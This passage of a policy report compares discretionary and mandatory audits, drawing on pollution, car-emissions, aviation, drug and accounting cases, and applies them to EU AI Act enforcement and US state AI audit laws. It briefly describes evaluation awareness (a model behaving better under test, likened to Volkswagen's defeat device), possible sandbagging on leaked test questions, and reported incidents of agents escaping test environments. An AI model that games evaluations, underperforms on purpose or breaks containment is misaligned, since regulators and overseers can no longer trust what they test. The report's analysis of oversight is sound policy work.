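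The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. It does support Stein and colleagues' expectation that auditors are more lenient when the company selects them. The board later adopted random assignment and a predetermined fee, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes.

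### Inspections in the United States

Inspections can change behaviour more where enforcement is stronger. Hanna and Oliva (2010) found that American factories regulated under the Clean Air Act cut their air emissions by 15% on average after an inspection. The effect was larger in industries where cutting pollution is cheap. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, if inspectors tended to visit when emissions were unusually high.

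Johnson, Levine and Toffel avoided this problem in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2017) by studying a programme in which the US workplace safety agency inspected some workplaces at random. In the version published in 2023, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented many more injuries by choosing workplaces better. Inspectors in Gujarat chose much better than chance, but a statistical model could improve on the US agency's choices. A regulator with good data on past harm may therefore get more from discretion if it uses that data alongside officials' instincts.

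### Volkswagen and a predictable test

Carmakers test their own vehicles and submit the results to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which must certify a model before it goes on sale. The agency can repeat the tests itself. For years it ran the same standard driving cycles as the manufacturers, so its checks were easy to predict.

Starting with its 2009 models, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that turned the emission controls fully on when it detected a test and turned them down in normal driving. About 600,000 vehicles passed, although some emitted nearly 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Evaluation awareness might similarly lead an AI model to behave better in tests than in use, even if nobody planned it.

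The EPA had the legal power to test cars in other ways but did not use it on these diesel cars, which looked like a low priority because diesels were a very small part of the American market. That was a sensible choice given what the agency knew, but it left a gap that a few randomly chosen road tests might have closed.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and California's air regulator had threatened not to certify its next diesel models. The threat worked because Volkswagen could not sell those models without the agencies' approval.

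EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication, reports that the US case cost Volkswagen $4.3 billion in civil and criminal penalties and that prosecutors indicted several executives and employees. The EPA began to vary its test cycles and measure emissions on the road. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Did Not Identify Volkswagen Emissions Cheating* (2018) concluded that the agency's controls now gave reasonable assurance of detecting fraud. The office is part of the EPA, but there is evidence for its conclusion. The Hill's *Watchdog* quotes the inspector general's finding that the EPA had used the new tests to catch other manufacturers. In 2017, for example, the agency accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to disclose software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles.

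### The 737 MAX and delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every component, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. It delegated most of the certification work for the 737 MAX, which it approved in 2017, to Boeing employees.

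The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated the plane was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing's early safety assessment assumed MCAS could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA officials responsible for reviewing the system did not know. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to FAA groups that did not talk to each other, so nobody at the FAA could easily see the system's full effect.

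The FAA could have reviewed MCAS itself, but it had no strong reason to, because the documents it received made the software look minor. It relied on Boeing's evidence both to decide what to delegate and to certify the aircraft. Delegation also put Boeing's employees in a difficult position. A congressional committee found that 39% of the employees authorised to act for the FAA who answered an internal Boeing survey in 2016 had perceived potential undue pressure.

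Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and the FAA did not let it fly again until November 2020. In a settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury later acquitted him.

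In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over which of their employees act on its behalf. The FAA had already taken back the job of approving each new MAX as it left the factory.

That did not solve the problems on the production line. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight, and the FAA responded with an audit of Boeing's production that it could have carried out a year earlier. Boeing failed 33 of the 89 checks, the *New York Times* reported.

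### Drug trials

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States runs its own clinical trials and must show that the drug is safe and effective. It usually sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each patient's data along with its conclusions, so the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. The FDA gets much more information from drug companies than any AI regulator gets from developers.

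Reanalyzing trial data can't reveal that a doctor invented the patients, so the FDA also has a discretionary power to inspect the clinics where a trial took place and compare the submitted data with medical records. The inspector general of its parent department estimated in 2007 that the agency had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. The agency often visits the sites that enrolled the most patients, so its inspections cover more of the important data than the 1% suggests.

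The FDA's inspection of a trial of the antibiotic Ketek was successful but had little effect. In 2001 the FDA asked the manufacturer, Aventis, for more evidence of safety, and the company submitted a study of about 24,000 patients. Inspectors visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, around 400, and uncovered fraud for which she later went to prison. In January 2003 the FDA presented the study to its outside advisers without telling them about these problems. It approved the drug in 2004, saying that it had relied on safety reports from countries where Ketek was already on sale. In 2007, after reports of liver failure, it withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

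The FDA caught the fraud and didn't rely on the tainted study in the end. But its advisers judged the drug on data that some officials knew to be unreliable. The agency has often failed to make its findings public. In 2015, Charles Seife, a journalism professor, identified 57 published trials in which FDA inspectors had found serious violations. Only three of the 78 articles about those trials mentioned the violations.

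### A fixed schedule with chosen targets

US inspections of accounting firms are partly mandatory and partly discretionary. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to check the firms that audit public companies. The big firms had previously reviewed each other. Deloitte gave a favourable review to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, at around the time Enron went bankrupt.

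By law, the PCAOB must inspect an audit firm every year if it audits more than 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if it audits fewer. The inspectors decide which audits to examine, choosing most because they look risky and some at random. Even a firm with a perfect record will be inspected, and it doesn't know in advance which files the inspectors will open.

The inspectors often decide that a firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its audit opinion. The table shows the share of examined audits in which they did so.

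| Year of inspection | Audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% |
| 2023 | 46% |
| 2024 | 39% |

These figures overstate the problem in ordinary audits because inspectors target audits they expect to have problems. Changes from year to year may also reflect which audits the inspectors chose. Only the randomly selected audits can show how the whole profession is doing, which is a good reason to include some in any scheme. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

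The best evidence that the inspections improve audits comes from countries that refused to let the PCAOB inspect local firms auditing companies listed in America. In 2016 Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting researcher, compared these firms with foreign firms that were open to inspection. The firms open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. China, one of the countries that refused, allowed full access only in 2022, after Congress threatened in 2020 to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges. Inspectors then found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they examined.

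The inspection scheme depends on keeping the choice of files secret. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, from people who had worked at the PCAOB or hoped to move to KPMG. They used the lists to review the files before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, and several of those involved faced criminal charges. KPMG knew that it would be inspected every year, but this alone did not make its staff confident in their ordinary work.

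### Learning from failures

In the cases that ended badly, the regulator already had the power it needed. The EPA could have tested Volkswagen's cars on the road, and the FAA could have reviewed MCAS itself. Requiring checks did not guarantee accurate reports either, since Gujarat's mandatory audits produced false ones for years. Checks worked better when the firm did not pay the checker and could not predict what the checker would look at, and when the regulator could withhold something valuable, such as a certificate or a stock exchange listing.

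However, people study Volkswagen, the 737 MAX and Ketek because something went wrong, and correct approvals get much less attention. The FAA has delegated parts of certification for decades, and American airlines went from 2009 to 2025 without a major fatal crash, so looking only at crashes would give a misleading picture of delegated certification. These cases can show how a check may fail, but not how often it does or whether a stricter system would have been worth its cost.

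The selection can also make relying on firms' data look safer than it is, because other firms may have cheated without being caught. Volkswagen's cheating lasted about six years and came to light because outsiders happened to test the right cars. Counting known scandals, or years without one, doesn't solve this problem.

The evidence from Gujarat doesn't have this weakness. Duflo and colleagues studied a large group of plants, most of which had never been in the news, and extra inspections or reformed audits were assigned among them at random. Some American workplace inspections were also assigned at random. Studies of these randomized checks are better evidence than the disasters of how well checks work in general. They are weaker evidence about rare, very large harms, because an inspector can measure a chimney's emissions in a few hours and one missed violation usually does little harm.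 No regulator has run a comparable experiment on rare, very large harms, so the evidence about them still comes mainly from disasters.

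## The European Commission's power to question developers and test models

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to question the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, demand changes and impose fines. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission decide whether and when to use these powers, so they are the main working example of a discretionary audit power over AI. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work.

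The developers' own duties took effect a year earlier, in August 2025. They must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm.

### From questions to fines

The Commission normally starts with a formal request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it may ask for the documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to assess whether they comply. It must state the request's legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may answer for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they write.

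Suppose Larkmoor sells its model in Europe and the AI Office doubts the letter about biological weapons. The office can ask for every run of the biology test, as a utility commission could in a data request.

The AI Office may also test the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The European Commission's text of Article 92 allows an evaluation on two grounds:

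- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, in particular after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The office can therefore test a model for compliance only after it has asked the developer questions and found the answers inadequate, but it can test a model to investigate systemic risk without asking first.

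The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It can formally warn the AI Office about a model by issuing a qualified alert. The words "in particular" mean that the office can act without an alert, and an alert doesn't force it to evaluate a model, because the article uses the word "may". An alert could still make inaction harder, because officials who ignored one would have to explain themselves if the model later caused harm. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request for information when the panel needs the answers for its own work.

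Under Article 93, the European Commission may ask a developer to meet its basic duties, such as documentation. It can ask for measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

On this wording, the Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could demand better safeguards, however worrying Larkmoor's written answers were. It could still ask Larkmoor to withdraw the model, which is a much blunter remedy. If Larkmoor proposed its own measures during talks, the Commission could also make them binding and close the matter. Larkmoor could not then quietly weaken them in the next version of its safety policy.

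Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it wrongly, ignoring a measure under Article 93, or refusing access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined up to €15 million, or three quarters of a year's revenue.

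The Commission can fine a developer only for acting "intentionally or negligently", so it might be able to fine Larkmoor for careless testing even if the company believed its own result.

| Power | When the Commission may use it | Known use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | When it needs the information to assess compliance | More than 30 companies in August, with further questions to two in November |
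| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | None |
| Request measures (Article 93) | To secure compliance, to reduce a risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict or remove a model | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | After finding an intentional or negligent breach and hearing the developer | None |

### The access a developer must give

Article 92 mentions access through an API (the interface that customers' software uses) and other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

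Under the regulation, the Commission may demand the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is using it. It may also demand every level of access the developer gives its employees, and the regulation's list isn't exhaustive. This is far more access than outside researchers had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not justify taking Larkmoor's weights to check a copyright policy.

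The decision that orders access must set a deadline, and it may also set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Slow access can ruin a test. If the AI Office wanted to give Larkmoor's model ten attempts at each of 100 questions, and Larkmoor allowed only 20 queries a day, the test would take 50 days. The regulation also forbids constraints that "materially impede" a proper evaluation. That would probably cover a filter that blocked every question about pathogens when the office wanted to find out what the model knew about them.

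The Commission may make the developer switch off any logging that could record the testers' activity, as far as is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the test. If Larkmoor could read the test questions, it could train its next model to do badly on them, much as KPMG's staff used leaked inspection lists.

Turning off the logs could make a breach harder to detect, though. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing old records of its agents' activity, and evaluators can lose control of an agent too. The Commission's testers would need good monitoring of their own before they ran a capable hacking model without the developer watching. Without a record, Larkmoor would also find it harder to show that a test had gone wrong.

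### Who may test, and how a developer can object

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI provider, has worked for the Commission before, or has had a contract with the developer or any other provider in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential, and have adequate information security.

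The regulation requires the Commission to consider such ties but doesn't automatically exclude anyone who has them. A strict ban might leave few candidates, because the organisations with the most experience of frontier models mostly gained it by working with developers. The Commission can therefore appoint a tester with recent industry contracts, and outsiders will have to trust its judgment about which contracts matter. But the Commission chooses the tester, rather than the developer, as the pollution board chose the auditors in Gujarat's reformed audits.

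The Commission normally finds experts through an open call, which it may use to build a standing list. Such a list would save time if a dangerous model appeared suddenly. The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire through ordinary public procurement.

A developer may object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria. This standard is high, probably because a developer could otherwise delay every test by objecting to the expert.

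The developer has stronger rights when it faces a fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, though it can ignore late replies. The developer can see the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. Named outside lawyers and technical experts can see nearly the whole file unredacted, but may not show it to the developer. This is much like the protective orders that utility commissions use.

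The Commission can reopen a case it has dropped, for example if it relied on misleading information or if the risks from the model change significantly.

A case of this kind could easily outlast the model it concerns. The Commission can order interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and it finds that the developer appears to have broken the Act. This partly addresses the problem that an audit after release comes too late. But the Commission would need evidence quickly, and unless it had already tested the model, most of that evidence would come from the developer or a whistleblower.

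### What an evaluation may miss

Article 92 covers testing a model, but many of the claims a regulator wants to check are about the company. Article 91 lets the Commission request documents about Larkmoor's procedures. Before requesting access to a model, the AI Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. California's utility commission can question any employee under oath, but neither of these powers gives EU officials that right.

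The AI Office has wider powers over some finished products. It also oversees AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and in those cases it can inspect premises and interview people, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. If Larkmoor sold a chatbot based on its model, an inspection of the chatbot might therefore give officials access to the company's premises. How far they could then ask about the underlying model is uncertain and untested.

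Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents, in which agents broke out of their developers' test environments. The Act has exemptions for research. People who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggested getting around them by treating the break-ins as failures to assess risk during internal research. If that argument fails, the Commission could have full access to a model on sale in Europe but little power over a stronger one that the developer keeps to itself.

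### Asking for access in the spring

Before August the Commission could only ask developers for information. In March 2026 an official told MLex, a regulatory news service, that some smaller providers had been forthcoming but larger ones had hesitated to share information, including through the mandatory summary of training data (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

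Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then raised alarm because of its hacking ability. Anthropic gave it only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that the Commission held "four to five meetings" with the company in the spring without getting as far as discussing whether the Commission would get access. Only Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model directly.

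In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a different model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, welcomed the offer and called it "an ideal outcome" for the talks with Anthropic too. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, he did not answer directly. He also gave no details of how officials would keep a powerful hacking model secure.

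Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before August, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe. ENISA advises on cybersecurity, but the AI Office enforces the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, pointed out that developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models from August.

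This case shows the limits of voluntary access. One company decided which model to offer, the other decided when and to whom, and the EU had no say. Legal powers would have given the Commission a say, but it would still have needed people able to test the model and a safe place to do it.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, almost certainly on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote on the weekend of 29 August. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on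 1 September.

The requests covered safety and copyright. On safety, the Commission asked how developers protect their models from online and physical theft, whether by people or by AI. It also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. On copyright, it asked companies how they comply with EU rules and requested the missing summaries of training data.

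More than 30 companies received the copyright questions, according to Euractiv and Mondaq. The Commission has not published a list of recipients or the number of companies that received the safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but that the Commission had not sent them to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. MLex reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

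### Whether companies had to answer

The August letters were titled "Simple request for information", Mätzler notes, and the word "simple" has caused some confusion. For AI systems, as opposed to models, Mondaq explains that the AI Office can send either a simple request, which a company may ignore, or a formal decision. If "simple" meant the same thing in the August letters, developers could have ignored them.

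But under Article 91, the provider of a general-purpose model "shall supply the information requested", and the article doesn't distinguish between simple requests and decisions. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request. The August requests to model developers were therefore legally binding, whatever their title.

Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer a request, the Commission can send another, and that the company risks a fine for not answering only after that. Article 91 doesn't mention a second request, so this looks like a matter of enforcement policy. That would be sensible for an honest company that missed a deadline, but it would also let a reluctant one delay for a few weeks without being fined.

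All the companies replied, Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November, so the question has not yet mattered.

### From general questions to specific ones

AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. In mid-September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported a spokesman as saying it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission also said it was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them.

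AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission first named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of its requests for information in October. Virkkunen also said that some developers were under competitive pressure and might release products they had not tested enough.

*EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office sent its requests after judging that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. That judgment alone would not have allowed a compliance evaluation, because Article 92 refers to information gathered under Article 91, and the companies had provided these documents voluntarily.

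The Commission put more pointed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon three days later (DN, *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*). It asked how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models were responsible, and what the companies had changed afterwards. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Bloomberg's unnamed sources date the incident questions to October, but Virkkunen's own account seems more reliable.

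Both companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen's remarks indicate that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), and Virkkunen added that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. The duty to report had produced separate reports, so the Commission had to use a request for information to ask for the total.

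### Whether any evaluation has begun

Nobody has reported an evaluation under Article 92, and probably none had begun by early December 2026. Bloomberg reported that month that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the two companies' answers.

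That statement concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't strictly rule out a test of another developer's model. There is also weaker evidence against such a test. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before any evaluation, and Uuk's summary of the Board's 18 November meeting lists topics such as autonomous vehicles and AI literacy but no planned test. The office could have consulted the Board privately, though. The Board next expects to meet in early March, but Article 92 doesn't require the consultation to take place at a meeting, so a test need not wait until then.

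The proceedings that Bloomberg describes would be a step towards a fine. The Commission could open them without testing anything, or it could test a model first, since the implementing regulation allows it to use its other powers before it opens a case.

### Criticism of the Commission's pace

One complaint is that the powers came too late, because developers had duties for a year before anyone could enforce them, and Mythos appeared during that year. The Commission replies in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office used the time to hold technical discussions with developers and build up the staff and procedures it would need, and that most of the relevant companies signed the Code of Practice. It calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where discussions are not enough.

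Discussions can teach an inexperienced regulator a great deal, and a company may speak more freely when it isn't facing a fine. But the official who spoke to MLex in March said that the larger providers, whose models matter most, had held back. Legislators had set the August 2026 date in the Act, so the AI Office could not have started earlier.

The slow pace since August is harder to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins in July, but the Commission did not ask how many incidents there were, or which models caused them, until 6 November. Those questions require no special expertise, and the AI Office could have included them in its August letters, which asked about security and monitoring in general.

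The Commission has a better defence for not testing any models yet. A test would have done little to explain the break-ins, which were past events inside the companies. The best evidence is in logs and internal records, which the Commission can obtain by asking. A test would be more useful for checking a claim like Larkmoor's that a model can't help someone make a weapon. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first, but the Act requires that order only for compliance tests. The AI Office could have used the systemic-risk ground to test a model in August.

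A coalition of civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter. As Uuk summarises it, they want the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results, for example.

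That would take more people. Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes six people three months, and ten of the 40 work on evaluations full-time. They could do six or seven a year. That might be enough to test one model from each of the leading developers, but not every new release. The scientific panel and hired experts would add capacity, but the panel's members are advisers, and the office's staff would still have to direct the work.

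The shortage matters less for a discretionary power than for a duty to test everything, because a few thorough, unpredictable tests a year could deter false claims. So far developers have no evidence that the office will test any models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued in May that the office's choices in the first months of enforcement would affect whether developers treated the Code of Practice as serious rules or as a voluntary gesture. Completing one evaluation, even of a model found to be safe, would probably improve the office's credibility more than another round of letters.

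Politics may also affect the decision. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. There is no evidence that this has delayed the Commission, but its discretion over when to act lets it wait for a better moment. If the law required the AI Office to test certain models every year, the Commission could answer the accusation by pointing to the schedule, though most of the companies on it would still be American.

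## Laws that require a check of every large developer

Illinois is the first US state to require regular audits of AI developers. Senate Bill 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). State officials can't exempt a company they trust or skip a year when they are busy. They won't carry out the audits themselves and will see less information than the auditors do.

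### What Illinois requires

The duty falls on "large frontier developers", which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Larkmoor, with $40 billion in revenue, qualifies. A company that had raised $5 billion from investors but had almost no revenue would be exempt from the audit, however dangerous its model was.

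The Act takes effect in two stages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large developers must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. From 1 January 2028, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and hire an auditor each year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The Act sets no date for the first audit report, so the public may not see one until late 2028 or later.

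The auditor checks compliance with only one section of the Act, the section on frameworks. Suppose Larkmoor commits in its framework to spend two weeks trying to draw out a model's best performance, but its staff spend two days. The auditor should catch this, because the section requires Larkmoor to comply with its own framework. The auditor doesn't have to ask whether a threshold of 50 correct answers makes sense, because the Act leaves each developer to define its own thresholds.

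The same section forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, this requires the auditor to consider whether Larkmoor's letter about biological weapons was true. The Act excuses a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an auditor could decide that Larkmoor was honest but acted unreasonably in giving the model a single attempt at each question. A less ambitious auditor could leave that question to lawyers and concentrate on the paperwork.

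The required audit doesn't cover the whole Act, although Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, says it does. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a section outside the audit. The auditor would look at Larkmoor's process for identifying incidents, which the framework must describe, but would not have to determine whether the company had reported them all.

Auditors may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published. The Act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct access to models, so an auditor who wanted to query Larkmoor's model would have to argue that it counts as material. Larkmoor can also make the auditor read documents on its premises and forbid notes or copies. These rules protect secrets, but without notes an auditor will struggle to defend a critical finding.

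### Who sees the Illinois report

The auditor gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. If officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to the redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the state from freedom of information requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during a lawsuit.

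This is probably the law's worst flaw. Suppose the auditor finds that a contractor could have copied Larkmoor's weights. Larkmoor has a good reason to keep that from the public, since thieves could use it, but no good reason to keep it from the Attorney General. Larkmoor must explain the character of each redaction, so officials would at least know that it had removed something about security.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and nobody else can sue under the Act. If a thorough audit costs $5 million, a developer that skipped three in a row would save $15 million and risk at most $7 million in fines. Large developers will probably hire auditors anyway, because open defiance would embarrass them and invite tougher laws.

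An annual audit of every developer removes the regulator's temptation to stop auditing, but however good the audits are, a $1 million fine can't deter a false claim worth $100 million to the developer. The published report may deter Larkmoor more than the fine, since customers, investors and plaintiffs' lawyers can read it.

### Reports without audits

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like Illinois, both states require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither requires an independent audit, according to Cooley. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to set a national standard in practice, because the developers operate in all three states.

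California's rule on false statements has the same good-faith exception as Illinois's and caps fines at $1 million per violation. New York caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers, so it will have specialist staff but no audits for them to read.

California and New York both considered requiring audits. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits from 2026. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have started them in 2030, but the legislature then removed them. New York's bill originally required annual audits, but its sponsors dropped the requirement before the bill passed. The audit clause in Illinois closely resembles the one New York dropped.

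Without audits, California relies on its own investigations, whistleblowers and contradictions outsiders notice in the published documents. These methods can expose a developer that says one thing in public and another to its staff. They are much less likely to expose Larkmoor's two days of testing, which only a few employees know about and may not think worth reporting.

### California's rules for auditors

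On 9 September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills regulating AI auditors. SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, according to the trade publication CIO Dive. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists the first as Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the second as Chapter 178. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January unless they set their own date.

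Sen. McNerney's office, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls SB 813 the first framework of its kind in the country. The law appears to set rules for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The register in AB 1405 had a similar limit when legislators debated it in 2025. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill then defined a "covered audit" as one that another state law required, and SB 53 requires none.

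An earlier draft of SB 813 was more ambitious. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a new state commission would have written two sets of standards, one for meeting California's legal requirements and a stricter one for substantially exceeding them, and developed procedures for suspending auditors. The two levels were a good idea, because an audit against the legal minimum gives a careful developer no way to show that it does better.

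A list of approved auditors is useful even if nobody has to use it yet, because a legislature that later wanted to require audits would not have to start by deciding who was qualified. Illinois, by contrast, requires audits but has no register, licence or list for auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would require two different checks, depending on the company's size.

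The federal bill would require an annual audit of any large developer, meaning one with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. Its wording is close to that in Illinois, but it would give the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. The audit would be narrower in scope, covering only whether the developer followed its own framework. The bill would send officials the redacted report, but a separate clause requires the developer to give them an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. If that clause survives, federal officials would see the unredacted report, which Illinois officials can't.

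A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. This verifier would judge whether the developer's framework, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, including for models that only the developer's staff use. The verifier could therefore question Larkmoor's threshold of 50 and the stronger model that Larkmoor's engineers had been using for months.

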